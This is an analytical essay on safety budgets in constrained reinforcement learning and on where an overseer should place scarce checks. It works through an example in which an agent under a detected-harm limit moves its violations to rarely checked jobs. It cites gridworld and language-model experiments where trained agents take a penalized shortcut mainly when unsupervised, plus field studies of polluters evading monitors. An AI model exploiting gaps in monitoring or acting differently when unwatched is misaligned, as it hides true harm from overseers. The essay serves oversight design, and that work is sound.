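# Where optimizing agents spend a safety budget, and how to allocate oversight in response

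## A limit on total harm and an overseer who cannot check everything

A safety budget limits the total or average harm that an agent may cause across many situations, with no separate limit for each one. The agent, which could be an AI system, a firm or a taxpayer, tries to do as well as possible within that limit. An overseer sets the limit and checks what the agent does. Most overseers can check only part of an agent's activity, and they check some kinds far more often than others. Because no situation has its own limit, the agent may choose where to use its allowance of harm, including in activities that are rarely checked. Will a capable agent move its rule-breaking to those activities, and if so, how should the overseer distribute the checks?

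### Reward, cost and a limit on the sum

The mathematical form of a safety budget comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical score. A *state* is the situation the agent is in, such as the position, speed and surroundings of a self-driving car. The agent's *policy* gives the probability that it will take each available action in each state. After each action the agent receives a *reward*, a number that measures how well the task is going. The best policy is the one with the highest expected total reward.

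Safety enters as a second number. Each action in each state also has a *cost*, which measures harm, and the designer puts a ceiling on the expected total. The result is a constrained Markov decision process, a model that Eitan Altman set out in 1999. ("Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action, not on the history before them.) Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, give the standard form:

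maximize J(π), subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

Here π is the policy, J(π) is its expected total reward, J_c(π) is its expected total cost, and d is the limit. Both totals usually discount the future, so harm next week counts a little less than the same harm today.

Limits come in other forms, and one machine can be under several at once. *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of an autonomous vehicle with a limit on fuel that must hold at every moment of the trip, a limit on CO2 that must hold in expectation, and a limit on the chance of too much wear. Only the CO2 limit has the form of the formula above, but that is the common form. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes seven ways of writing a safety limit and counts the expected total among the most popular. *Towards Probabilistically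 Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still treats it as the standard one. Limits on average harm also appear in the training of language models.

### Why designers limit totals

Part of the reason is mathematical convenience. Cost accumulates the same way reward does, so, as Wachi and colleagues explain, a designer can reuse much of the existing theory for reward. Let x(s,a) be how often an agent following a given policy visits state s and takes action a there. Expected total reward is the sum of x(s,a) times the reward r(s,a), and expected total cost is the sum of x(s,a) times the cost c(s,a). Both are linear in x, so finding the best policy becomes a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently at moderate size.

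For larger problems, algorithms set a penalty λ for each unit of harm and look for the policy that maximizes reward minus λ times harm. They raise λ when the agent exceeds the limit and lower it when the agent is under the limit. For any one limit, λ is a single number, so a unit of harm carries the same penalty wherever the agent causes it.

Learning is harder under a limit that must hold at every step, because the agent must not break it even through bad luck. Kushwaha and colleagues note that engineers often enforce such limits from outside the agent, with a filter or "shield" that blocks unsafe actions before they happen.

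A limit on total harm also leaves the agent room to work. *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP* (2021) describes "budget tasks", in which costly behaviour is undesirable but allowed to some extent, and contrasts them with tasks such as making a simulated humanoid run without ever falling over. A lot of useful work resembles the budget tasks. A delivery robot that may never brush against anything will stay out of every crowded corridor, while one with a small allowance can use it on the trips where it helps most. This freedom doesn't weaken the limit as long as somebody sees all the harm.

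Replacing the limit with a fixed-weight penalty on harm means someone has to find the right weight, and there may not be one. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives a small patrol problem as an example. An agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions, and as much of the remaining time as it can in another region between them. Tossing a fair coin to choose between the two moves available at each point solves the problem exactly, but no fixed weighting of the three rewards can ensure that the agent learns a policy that meets the requirement.

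A limit on an expected total is soft. An agent with a budget of 10 units a day can do 20 units of harm today and none tomorrow and still average 10. *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (2021) uses "safety budget" for a stricter limit. The agent starts with an allowance of M units of damage, each unit it sustains reduces what remains, and the total must stay within M with probability one. Only the soft limit lets an unlucky run exceed the budget, but neither limit restricts where the harm falls.

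### Why checks are scarce, and uneven

In the textbook model, a constrained Markov decision process, nobody has to look for harm. *Certified Safety Curation* (2026) points out that the model's definition includes a cost function, which measures harm, and that the benchmarks researchers use to compare algorithms apply this function to every step.

Outside the benchmarks, someone has to check whether the agent behaved safely, and checking takes a lot of effort. *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car. To judge whether an overtaking manoeuvre was risky, an evaluator must consider the neighbouring vehicles and pedestrians as well as the car, and cannot feasibly do so for every trip. The paper's algorithm therefore shows the evaluator only trips that contain enough unfamiliar situations, and stops asking once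 nothing is new. It uses the answers to learn an estimate of the cost, which replaces the evaluator's judgment on all other trips.

Tax enforcement is a larger example. The US Internal Revenue Service closed 497,621 audits in fiscal year 2025, according to its *Compliance presence*. For tax year 2021, it examined 6.6% of individual returns reporting income of $10 million or more, 3.9% of those reporting between $5 million and $10 million, and 0.9% of those reporting between $1 million and $5 million. Over the past decade, the number of returns has grown while the resources for examining them have shrunk.

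Those percentages are roughly monitoring rates. The monitoring rate in a situation is the probability that the overseer checks an act there. The match is inexact because the IRS picks some returns at random and others by computerized screening, so two people in the same bracket may face different odds.

Human supervision of AI agents is uneven too. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), from the AI company Anthropic, examined how customers use the company's models to carry out tasks with software tools. Humans were involved in some way in 87% of tool uses on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and in 67% on highly complex tasks, such as writing a compiler. One likely reason is that approving each step becomes less practical as the steps multiply. Experience seems to matter as well. New users of the company's coding agent let it run with no manual approval in about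 20% of sessions, while users who had completed 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

These findings do not measure how often users monitored the agent. "Human involvement" is a broader category than checking, and experienced users also interrupted the agent more often than new users did, in around 9% of turns compared with 5%. Still, step-by-step approval was least common on the long and complicated tasks, where a reviewer would have the most to read.

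Software can do some of the checking, but that takes resources too. In *The Agent Knew* (2026), the AI monitor needed at least four times as much computation to review an action as the agent had used on its own turn, even in the configuration that used the least computation.

### Harm done and harm detected

A violation is an act that breaks a safety rule and causes some harm, whether or not anyone sees it. When some acts go unchecked, a limit on total harm can cover either all violations (a *true-harm budget*) or only those that checks find (a *detected-harm budget*).

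Suppose an agent commits n violations, each doing h units of harm, in a place with monitoring rate m, and that checks never miss a violation. The agent uses up n × h of a true-harm budget but, on average, only m × n × h of a detected-harm budget. For example, at a monitoring rate of 20%, twenty violations of one unit each do 20 units of harm, of which about 4 are detected.

An overseer who wants a true-harm budget can unintentionally impose a detected-harm budget instead. If the rule is "no more than 10 units a day" and the overseer calculates the daily total from inspection reports, every unchecked act counts as zero. When the agent's rewards, penalties or shutdowns depend on those reports, the agent is under a detected-harm budget, however the rule is worded.

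*Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) studies a related problem, in which an agent cannot always see its own reward. In the paper's model, the environment produces a true reward at every step, and a monitor either passes it on unchanged or returns a blank. The paper gives the example of a human supervisor who scores the agent and then leaves. The agent stops receiving scores, but its task is unchanged, and the supervisor would give the same scores if present.

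The same reasoning applies to a safety budget, except that here the overseer is the one with missing observations. Harm occurs whether or not a check finds it, so the overseer has to choose what to assume about outcomes that go unobserved. A detected-harm budget counts any undetected harm as zero, whereas the algorithm of Kazemipour and colleagues ends up assuming the worst about any outcome that it can never observe.

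A true-harm budget is easy to apply where harm can be measured automatically. A simulator can compute the harm from every step, and a meter on a chimney can record emissions around the clock. The budget is harder to apply where finding the harm takes a separate inspection that somebody has to pay for.

### What a check does besides counting

Some checks only record violations, while others also block or punish them. In *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) makes a similar distinction between detective and preventive controls and tells federal managers to prioritize preventive ones.

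If a check only records a violation, the harm still happens and the agent keeps its gain. A check that blocks the violation prevents both, so at monitoring rate m, blocking multiplies the expected gain and the expected harm of each attempt by 1 − m. Punishment comes too late to prevent the harm from that violation, but it makes violations less attractive by reducing the agent's expected payoff from g to g − mF, where g is the gain from a violation and F is the penalty for each one found.

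A 50% monitoring rate can therefore matter a great deal or hardly at all, depending on whether the overseer stops the acts it sees or only records them.

### An agent with three kinds of job

In a small example, an agent does three kinds of job, A, B and C. Each kind gives it 100 chances a day to take an unsafe shortcut, such as releasing software without testing it. The shortcuts are worth different amounts to the agent, but each does 1 unit of harm.

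| Job | Chances per day | Gain per shortcut | Harm per shortcut | Checks per day | Monitoring rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 5 | 1 | 50 | 50% |
| B | 100 | 4 | 1 | 20 | 20% |
| C | 100 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 5% |

The overseer makes 75 checks a day, choosing jobs at random within each kind. A check always finds a shortcut if the agent took one, and in the basic version it only records what it finds. The overseer cannot tell beforehand which jobs contain a shortcut, so many checks find nothing.

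The budget is an average of 10 units of harm a day. An agent that took all 300 shortcuts would gain 1,200 and do 300 units of harm, thirty times the limit.

As a constrained Markov decision process this is about as small as they come. The state is the kind of job, the agent has two actions in each state (do the job properly or take the shortcut), and a policy is just three probabilities. Write a, b and c for the average number of shortcuts a day in the three kinds of job, each somewhere between 0 and 100. The agent wants to make

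5a + 4b + 3c

as large as possible. Under a true-harm budget it must keep

a + b + c ≤ 10

and under a detected-harm budget it must keep

0.5a + 0.2b + 0.05c ≤ 10.

The example is simpler than a real case would be. The agent knows every number in the table, including the monitoring rates, which a real agent might have to guess or learn. The harm from each shortcut does not grow as the agent takes more of them, and a shortcut in one job has no effect on the other two. The overseer has put most of the checks where the agent is most tempted to take shortcuts, which seems sensible.

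Where will the agent take shortcuts under each of the two budgets? Where should the overseer put the 75 checks, given that the agent can change its plans whenever the overseer moves them?

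## Predicting where the agent will break the rule

An agent with a safety budget does best by using it where each unit brings the largest gain. To predict where the agent will break the rule, an overseer therefore needs to know how much a violation in each place is worth to the agent and how much of the budget it uses. Under a detected-harm budget, a violation in a rarely checked place uses very little.

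### One price for every place

Suppose there are several situations, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. In situation i the agent has N_i chances to violate the rule and takes x_i of them. Each violation gains it g_i and does h_i units of harm. The agent's problem is to

maximize Σ g_i x_i, subject to Σ w_i h_i x_i ≤ B and 0 ≤ x_i ≤ N_i

where B is the budget and w_i is the fraction of the harm that counts against it. Under a true-harm budget w_i is 1 everywhere. Under a detected-harm budget it equals the monitoring rate m_i.

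The penalty λ from the previous section acts as a price on each unit of budget. Subtracting what the agent pays gives the Lagrangian:

L = Σ g_i x_i − λ(Σ w_i h_i x_i − B) = Σ (g_i − λ w_i h_i) x_i + λB

The final term, λB, does not depend on what the agent does, and every other term involves only one situation. For a given λ, then, the agent can decide about each situation separately. If g_i is larger than λ w_i h_i, each violation in situation i adds to the total, and the agent takes all N_i chances. If g_i is smaller, it takes none. If the two are equal, any number is as good as any other. Dividing both sides by w_i h_i gives a rule with the same price everywhere:

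violate in situation i if g_i / (w_i h_i) > λ

The correct λ is the one at which the agent uses exactly B. To find it, start with a very high price, at which no violation is worthwhile, and lower it. The situation with the highest ratio comes in first, followed by the others in order, until the budget runs out. This usually happens partway through a situation, and the ratio there is the price. (If the budget is large enough to cover every profitable violation, the price is zero and the limit has no effect.)

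A swap argument gives the same answer. Suppose an agent breaks the rule where the ratio is 10 while it still has unused chances to break it where the ratio is 60. By moving one unit of budget from the first to the second, it gives up 10 and gains 60. Only an agent that has used its budget on the highest ratios first has no such swap left.

### Solving the example

In the example with three kinds of job, every shortcut does 1 unit of harm and the budget is 10 units a day. Under a true-harm budget, the ratios therefore equal the gains, which are 5 in A, 4 in B and 3 in C. The agent takes 10 shortcuts, all in A, and gains 50, regardless of the monitoring rates.

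Under a detected-harm budget, the agent ranks shortcuts by gain divided by monitoring rate, which reverses the order. A shortcut in C gains only 3 but adds an average of 0.05 to the recorded total, so its ratio is 60. The ratio is 20 in B and 10 in A. The agent takes all 100 shortcuts in C, which uses 5 units of the budget, and spends the other 5 on 25 shortcuts in B.

| Job | Gain per unit of true harm | Gain per unit of detected harm | Shortcuts under a true-harm budget | Shortcuts under a detected-harm budget | Average number detected (detected-harm budget) |
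|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 4 | 20 | 0 | 25 | 5 |
| C | 3 | 60 | 0 | 100 | 5 |

The agent now does 125 units of harm a day, and the inspection reports show 10. Its gain is 400 instead of 50.

The overseer might try to correct for the shortcuts that checks miss. With 75 checks for 300 jobs, the average check rate is 25%, so 10 detected shortcuts would suggest about 40 in all. That estimate is still less than a third of the true number, because the agent took its shortcuts on jobs where the check rate averages only 8%.

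The inspection results are much more informative separately than as a total. The overseer finds nothing in 50 checks of A, about 5 shortcuts in 20 checks of B, and a shortcut in every one of the 5 checks of C. Inverse weighting, which divides each detected violation by the monitoring rate where it was found, would recover the 125.

### The most harm a detected-harm budget allows

An overseer who knows nothing about the agent's gains can still put a ceiling on the harm. Let m_min be the lowest monitoring rate in any situation, and suppose it is above zero. Every m_i is at least m_min, so

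m_min × Σ h_i x_i ≤ Σ m_i h_i x_i ≤ B

Dividing by m_min gives

Σ h_i x_i ≤ B / m_min

True harm is at most the budget divided by the lowest monitoring rate. This bound holds whether or not the agent is clever or maximizing anything, provided that it stays within the budget on average and the overseer has the monitoring rates right.

In the example, the ceiling is 10 / 0.05 = 200 units of harm. The agent stops at 125 only because C has 100 jobs a day. If C had 200 jobs a day at the same 5% rate, the agent would reach the ceiling.

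Given the number of jobs, 125 is the most harm any agent could do within this budget. An agent trying to do as much harm as possible would also start with C and then move to B. The agent in the example makes the same choices without aiming for harm, because the monitoring rates differ much more than the gains do.

If a situation has no checks, the bound disappears. Violations there use none of the budget, so only the number of chances limits them. If the overseer stopped checking C, the agent would take its 100 shortcuts there and use the whole budget on 50 more in B, for 150 units of harm.

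### When the most watched place is the best place to cheat

The agent compares ratios of gain to monitoring rate, so a large enough gain can lead it to break the rule where checks are frequent instead of where they are rarest.

Suppose shortcuts in A become more valuable while everything else stays the same. At a gain of 10, the ratio in A reaches 20 and matches the ratio in B. Above that, the agent still fills C first but spends the remaining 5 units of budget on 10 shortcuts in A, for 110 units of harm. Once the gain passes 30, the ratio in A exceeds 60, and the agent spends its whole budget on 20 shortcuts in A, about 10 of which the overseer detects.

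So the same overseer, with the same checks and limit, could face 125 units of harm or 20, depending on how much a shortcut in A is worth to the agent, which the overseer may not know. When violations in two places do equal harm, the agent prefers the less monitored place only if the monitoring rates differ by a larger factor than the agent's gains. A is monitored at ten times the rate of C, so the agent prefers A only if a shortcut there is worth more than ten times as much as one in C.

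### Risk at the corner

Violations can cluster in one place without the agent hiding anything. *Risk Allocation for Multi-agent Systems using Tâtonnement* (Ono and Williams, 2009) gives the example of a racing driver who wants to finish as fast as possible while limiting the chance of a crash to 0.01%. The best path runs mostly down the middle of the straight and comes close to the wall at the corner, because driving near the wall is dangerous anywhere but saves much time only at the corner.

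*Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (Ono, Williams and Blackmore, 2014) compares two ways of setting a safety margin for the same car, with total risk limited to 0.1%. One driver keeps the same distance from the wall all the way round. A better driver narrows the margin at the corner and widens it everywhere else, which shortens the path without raising the limit.

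In risk allocation, the planner divides the permitted probability of failure, Δ, into parts δ_1, δ_2, ..., one for each point where something could go wrong. The probability of at least one failure is never more than the sum of the separate probabilities, so any division that adds up to Δ respects the limit. The method is slightly too cautious. If the separate failures are independent, a 1% limit produces a true risk of about 0.99%. The planner chooses the division and the path together.

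In the car example, unlike the three jobs, each further step towards the wall saves less time than the one before, so the driver spreads the risk over more than one point. At the best division, the last bit of risk saves the same amount of time at every point where the driver takes risk. This time saved per unit of risk is again λ.

A crash counts against the limit whether or not anyone is watching, so this is a true-harm budget, and cameras at the corner would not change the best path. This suggests that changing the monitoring rates while keeping the gains fixed can help distinguish an agent that is following value from one that is exploiting gaps in the checks. As long as checks only record what they find, an agent under a true-harm budget has no reason to change where it breaks the rule, while an agent under a detected-harm budget often does.

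### Several agents, one price

Ono and Williams extend the idea to agents that share a budget. In their example, two unmanned aircraft, a water tanker and a reconnaissance craft, are fighting a forest fire. Losing either one ends the mission, and the probability of that must stay below 0.1%. Flying low is risky but helps both aircraft, and it helps the tanker much more.

The aircraft divide the risk by trading it. A part of the program called the auctioneer sets a price for risk, and each aircraft calculates how much it would buy at that price. The auctioneer raises the price if total demand is above 0.1% and lowers it if demand is below 0.1%, until demand equals supply. Economists call this process tâtonnement.

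In a simulation, the tanker ended up with 99.2% of the risk and the reconnaissance craft with 0.8%. The tanker used nearly all of its share directly above the fire. The total cost came within 0.01% of a central planner's, although the market's participants need to exchange only prices and demands.

Agent i chooses its risk Δ_i to minimize J_i(Δ_i) + pΔ_i, where J_i is its lowest achievable operating cost at that level of risk and p is the price per unit of risk. All agents pay the same price, so the risk goes to the agents whose operating costs it reduces most.

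Now suppose the overseer penalizes only what checks detect. Agent i's expected penalty is then m_i p per unit, so an agent that the overseer rarely checks faces a lower one.

Suppose each of the three kinds of job goes to a separate agent, and the agents bid for a daily supply of 10 units of detected harm. At a price of 15, agents B and C would take all their shortcuts and use 25 units, so the price has to rise. At 25, only agent C would buy, using 5 units, so the price has to fall. The market settles at 20. Agent A would pay an average of 10 for a shortcut worth 5, so it buys nothing. Agent B would pay 4 for a shortcut worth 4, and takes 25 shortcuts. Agent C pays 1 for a shortcut worth 3, and takes all 100.

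The total is again 125, but this time no agent has moved a violation from one place to another. Each agent has only one kind of job and responds to the price it faces. If checks caught everything, the price would settle at 5 and agent A would buy all 10 units.

Pollution permits are traded in a real market of this general kind, although enforcement works differently. A firm must hold permits for everything it emits, and it may try to get by with fewer. *A Laboratory Investigation of Compliance Behavior under Tradable Emissions Rights* (Murphy and Stranlund, 2005) models an inspector who audits each firm with a known probability and fines it for missing permits. A firm that cares only about expected cost complies if the permit price is no higher than the audit probability times the fine for a slight violation. The firm's cost of reducing pollution does not affect this decision, because each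 missing permit saves every firm the same amount, the price of a permit. Calel et al. (2023) point out that this removes the usual reason for giving past offenders extra attention.

Murphy and Stranlund assume that every firm has the same chance of an audit. If the chances differ, their condition supports a stronger prediction than the price rule for a single agent. Suppose a permit costs 10 and the fine is 40 for each missing permit. Firms with at least a 25% chance of an audit will comply and the rest will not, whatever their costs. Trading has made the firms' gains equal, so no firm has an unusually large gain that would outweigh a high chance of an audit.

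In an emissions permit market, auditing some firms more often can lead others to violate more. The firms under closer watch buy more permits, which raises the price, so other firms save more by going without them. In a laboratory experiment, Murphy and Stranlund (2004), in *Direct and Market Effects of Enforcing Emissions Trading Programs*, found that enforcement reduced violations directly but also had an opposing effect through the permit price. In their later model, when the price rises, a firm that is already violating increases its violations in inverse proportion to its audit probability. If the fine for each further missing permit rises at the same steady rate for every firm, one with a 5% chance of an audit increases its violations ten times as much as one with a 50% chance.

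The experiments in the 2005 paper mostly support the theory. Students traded permits to produce an imaginary good, and their gains from production had no detectable effect on their violations. When the experimenters banned trading, students who gained more from production violated more. However, students who were expected to buy permits, based on the theory, violated more than expected sellers did, a difference the theory does not predict.

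### Training can do this without any plan

A training algorithm can produce a program that breaks the rule where the overseer isn't looking, even if the program has no notion of an overseer.

Suppose the algorithm from the previous section, which adjusts λ until recorded harm meets the limit, records zero harm for every unchecked job. Training starts with an agent that takes all 300 shortcuts. Recorded harm is 50 units a day from A, 20 from B and 5 from C. The total of 75 is over the limit, so λ rises. When λ passes 10, the average penalty for a shortcut in A exceeds its gain, and training removes the shortcuts there. The total is now 25, which is still too high. At a λ of about 20, shortcuts in B begin to disappear. When 25 of them remain, the total is 10 and λ stops rising. The shortcuts in C all remain, because training would not remove them until λ reached 60.

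The result is the 125 shortcuts of the detected-harm solution. The program does not represent monitoring rates. Each shortcut counts as 0.5 against the safety budget in A, 0.2 in B and 0.05 in C.

Leike, Martic and colleagues ran an early experiment on this in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017). The agent moves around a small grid and earns 50 points for reaching a goal, minus 1 for each step. The short route crosses a yellow tile. A supervisor is present in half of the episodes, and the agent loses 30 points for crossing the tile only in those episodes. The agent can see whether the supervisor is there. The experimenters also keep a hidden score that deducts 30 points for crossing whether or not the supervisor is present. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which uses the same test, gives the unsupervised shortcut a visible score of 47 and a true score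 of 17.

Leike and colleagues trained agents with two standard algorithms, and both learned to take the short route when the supervisor was absent. The agents had learned which route scored higher in each kind of episode. Their networks had only two hidden layers of 100 units each, so it's hard to believe they planned to deceive anyone.

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, repeated the test with language models, which read the grid as text. Before training, four small open models scored near the minimum, with no comparable gap between the visible and hidden scores. Training on the visible score produced a gap. In the largest model, with 14 billion parameters, the visible score reached about 40 and the hidden score about 25, though training had not fully converged when the run ended. Encouraging the models to explore, or showing them more of their own past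 moves, did not remove the problem.

The gap alone does not prove that a model behaves differently when the supervisor is present. A model that crosses the tile every time will also show a gap of 15 points, because the visible score leaves out the 30-point penalty in half of the episodes. Çağatan and Zhao tested four larger models without training them on the task, and found that they took the short route whether or not the supervisor was there. The models' instructions did not mention the penalty, so they had no reason to avoid the tile. But a model that always crosses can average at most 32 visible points (47 without the supervisor and 17 with). The trained 14-billion-parameter model scored about 40, so it must have avoided the tile in many of the supervised episodes.

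Whether an agent breaks the rule when unsupervised depends heavily on the training signal it gets for unsupervised actions. *Parenting* (2019) has a human guide the agent's choices, and unsupervised actions produce no training signal at all, rather than a penalty of zero. After training with the supervisor present, the agent kept to its safe route in 96 of 100 trials with the supervisor gone. In the other four it ran into a wall. The agent never had an unsupervised episode in which the shortcut seemed to carry no penalty, so it hadn't learned to take it. The test was easy, though, because little else in the grid changed when the supervisor left.

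### Rewards that count when nobody sees them

*Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) builds this distinction into the definition of the task. It gives the example of a household robot that spills water while its owner is out. Nobody scolds the robot, but the spill is just as bad as it would have been with the owner at home.

Kazemipour and colleagues later built on this model, in which a monitor sometimes hides the agent's true reward. The monitor may also have rewards or costs of its own, such as a charge for asking a human. The agent tries to maximize

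E[Σ γ^t (r_t^e + r_t^m)]

where r^e is the true reward from the environment, r^m is the reward from the monitor, and γ discounts later rewards. The sum includes r^e even when the agent sees only a blank. In the terms of the price rule, the weight w is 1 everywhere. An agent that solved this problem for the three jobs, with a true-harm limit, would take its 10 shortcuts in A.

Parisi and colleagues warn that an agent that treats missing feedback as neutral (zero) may conclude that a harmful action is as good as a useful one. They also say that the agent should not treat avoiding the monitor as a way to escape negative feedback.

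An agent may still have an innocent reason to avoid the monitor. *Beyond Optimism* (2024) describes an agent that can switch monitoring on with a button but is penalized for each observation. Its best policy is to leave monitoring off and walk straight to the reward, which it receives without seeing. Low use of monitoring is therefore poor evidence of concealment when the agent is penalized for monitoring.

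The monitoring rate still affects how fast the agent can learn. In the example, if the agent took every shortcut, the overseer would need 2 days to check 100 of them in A, 5 days in B and 20 days in C. Where a reward can never be seen, Kazemipour and colleagues show that no algorithm can guarantee finding the best policy, so theirs assumes the worst. An agent can also generalize from watched situations to unwatched ones, but it may overgeneralize. Mohammedalamen et al., in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, therefore train agents to act cautiously where they cannot observe the reward.

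### What has to be true of the agent

The prediction of 125 shortcuts depends on the agent knowing or learning the monitoring rates. If it believed that the overseer checked every kind of job at the average rate of 25%, it would pursue the largest gain and take 40 shortcuts in A, expecting the overseer to find 10, but the overseer would find 20. An agent that can adjust its behaviour after exceeding the limit will soon learn that A is a bad place to take shortcuts, and training provides this kind of correction.

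Choosing jobs at random within each kind hides which job the overseer will check next, but not how often it checks that kind. In the gridworld, the agent could see before every episode whether the supervisor was there. If it couldn't tell, the shortcut would average 32 visible points. Çağatan and Zhao put the best achievable hidden score at about 40, so the long route would be the better choice. Leike and colleagues suggest randomized inspections for this reason. In the three-job example, the checks are already random, but the agent exploits the difference in how often the overseer checks each kind of job.

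The agent must also be able to move its violations, or share a budget with others who can break the rule elsewhere. If C had only 10 jobs a day, the agent would take 10 shortcuts there and an average of 47.5 in B, and true harm would fall from 125 to 57.5. Moving may also take extra effort. If each shortcut in C required more than 2 extra units of effort, B would have the better ratio, and the agent would take 50 shortcuts in B and none in C.

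Finally, the price rule assumes that the agent considers only averages. Suppose the agent loses a large amount L, instead of one unit of budget, each time a shortcut is detected. An agent that considers only averages takes a shortcut if its gain exceeds m × L. It gives up shortcuts in A once L passes 10, in B once L passes 20, and in C only once L passes 60. A more cautious agent might avoid shortcuts in C when L is 50, because it gives more weight to a one-in-twenty chance of losing 50 than to a certain loss of 2.5. Rarely checked places are less attractive to such an agent than the price rule implies.

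In their 2005 experiments with students, Murphy and Stranlund compared a 70% chance of an audit with a 35% chance and larger fines, chosen so that the average fine for each missing permit was the same. Permit prices did not differ significantly, as one would expect if the students cared mainly about averages. But a 35% chance is not small, and the students earned only about $14 on average from the trading, so the experiments are weak evidence about an agent that faces a small chance of losing everything.

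## Whether people and firms move violations to unwatched places

In Murphy and Stranlund's laboratory experiment, the experimenters could count every violation the students committed. Overseers in the field can't, and inspection records are a poor substitute because the same number of detected violations can accompany very different amounts of harm.

A convincing field test must keep measuring behaviour when the checks stop. The pattern of checking must also be unrelated to anything else that affects behaviour. Overseers tend to check where they already suspect trouble, so simply comparing checked and unchecked places confuses the effect of the checks with the reasons for them. Finally, the test needs a placebo, a place with the same pattern where nobody has a reason to respond to it. If a gap in behaviour appears there too, something other than the checks is causing it.

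### Air monitors that run one day in six

Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, studied a US setting that meets all these conditions. The Clean Air Act requires counties to keep particles in outdoor air below national limits. During his study period, 2001 to 2013, one limit was a three-year average of 15 micrograms of fine particles per cubic metre. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) judges compliance from a network of monitors, and 42% of them took a sample only one day in six. Most of the work is manual, so daily sampling cost about $41,000 a year per site, compared with $21,000 for sampling one day in six, according to EPA figures from 1993. The agency published each year's sampling dates in advance.

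A limit on an average that counts only the sampled days is close to a detected-harm budget, with a monitoring rate of 100% on one day in six and zero on the other five. If a county breaks the limit, factories that want to expand there must install the cleanest technology available, whatever it costs, and the EPA can block highway projects.

To get readings for every day, Zou used a NASA satellite that passes over at about 10:30 each morning and records how airborne particles scatter and absorb sunlight. He compared readings around 1,193 monitoring sites on sampled and unsampled days. The satellite is cruder than a ground monitor because it measures the whole column of air at a single moment, but there is no reason to expect this limitation to affect sampled and unsampled days differently.

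The comparison is fair because neither the weather nor the working week follows a six-day cycle. If one sample falls on a Tuesday, the next falls on a Monday.

Particle levels were flat across the five unsampled days and 1.6% lower on the sampled day, which is about the usual difference between weekdays and weekends. Adjusting for weather, season and location did not change the result.

Zou then looked for the gap in places where nobody had a reason to create one. He found none around sites that sampled every day, or around more than 800 monitors for hazardous pollutants, most of which followed the one-in-six calendar but had no legal limit attached. The most informative comparison uses 490 one-in-six sites that closed permanently. Because the calendar continued, he could still tell which days they would have sampled. The gap was about 2.1% while the sites operated, and it disappeared after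 they closed.

The small gap of 1.6% is an average over times when the limit mattered a great deal and times when it hardly mattered. The gap was more than 7% if a county's fine-particle level had been above 15 micrograms in the previous month, and almost zero if the air had recently been clean. The price rule predicts this, since the price is zero for an agent well inside its budget.

Local governments probably contributed to the gap. Counties, not individual factories, pass or fail the national limits, and factories rarely see last month's readings. When local agencies expect bad air, they issue warnings that ask people to drive less and save energy, and they have some discretion over the timing. Across 6,232 warnings, one was 10% more likely to begin on a sampled day than on an unsampled one. That amounts to only about 100 extra warnings, and a warning reduces traffic by just 1.5% to 3%,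 so warnings are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

Industry may account for some of the rest. Counties with a lot of wood product manufacturing were more likely to have large gaps. Wood plants run at roughly 60% of capacity, so they can postpone a day's production. Power plants emit more particles, but many of them run around the clock, and turning one down for a day would be very costly.

Sampling twice as often seems to remove most of the problem. Around sites that sampled one day in three, the gap was under 0.3% and not statistically significant. However, Zou did find a response around those sites that were far from any daily monitor.

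### Cutting back on one day, or moving to another

A gap between sampled and unsampled days can arise in two ways. Suppose a county would emit 100 units every day if nobody took samples. It could cut emissions on the sampled day to 98.4 units and leave the other five days unchanged, for a six-day total of 598.4. Or it could move about 1.3 units from the sampled day to the other five, keeping the total at 600. The satellite would show a gap of about 1.6% in either case.

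Zou used the closed sites to test whether counties had moved pollution from sampled days to other days or only suppressed it on sampled days. If they had moved it, closing a monitor should have raised levels on the formerly sampled days and lowered them on the others. Compared with sites in the same state that stayed open, levels rose on the formerly sampled days and barely changed on the rest. This suggests that counties had been holding pollution down on sampled days without adding to it on other days.

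The evidence for suppression is weaker than the evidence for the gap. In the example above, moving pollution adds only about 0.3% to the level on each unsampled day. Zou estimated that closing a monitor raised average pollution by 0.87%, which was not statistically significant, so a small amount of displacement would be hard to detect in such data.

Under suppression, sampling an extra day reduces harm on that day and adds none elsewhere, whereas under displacement the harm moves to days that remain unwatched. In both cases, the sampled days are cleaner than the rest, so an overseer who uses them to estimate total harm will underestimate it.

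In the previous section's training example, the penalties suppressed shortcuts in A and B without displacing any to C, because the agent was already taking every shortcut there. Displacement usually requires either something the agent must deal with somehow, such as a tax bill or a ship's waste oil, or a budget that it can spend elsewhere.

Vollaard (2017), in *Temporal displacement of environmental crime*, used records from surveillance flights to study illegal oil discharges from ships in the Dutch part of the North Sea. Discharges were more common after sunset, when radar can still detect a slick but the evidence needed to convict a crew is much harder to gather. Nightfall suits this kind of test because it shifts by several hours between winter and summer, while ships sail at all hours. A ship that doesn't empty its tanks at noon still has the oil at midnight, so displacement is the more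 likely explanation, although records of slicks can't be used to trace one ship's oil through the day.

### Monitors that stop at convenient times

Sometimes the party being monitored also controls the monitor. US states run their own air monitors, and the EPA typically lets each monitor miss up to 25% of its required samples in a quarter.

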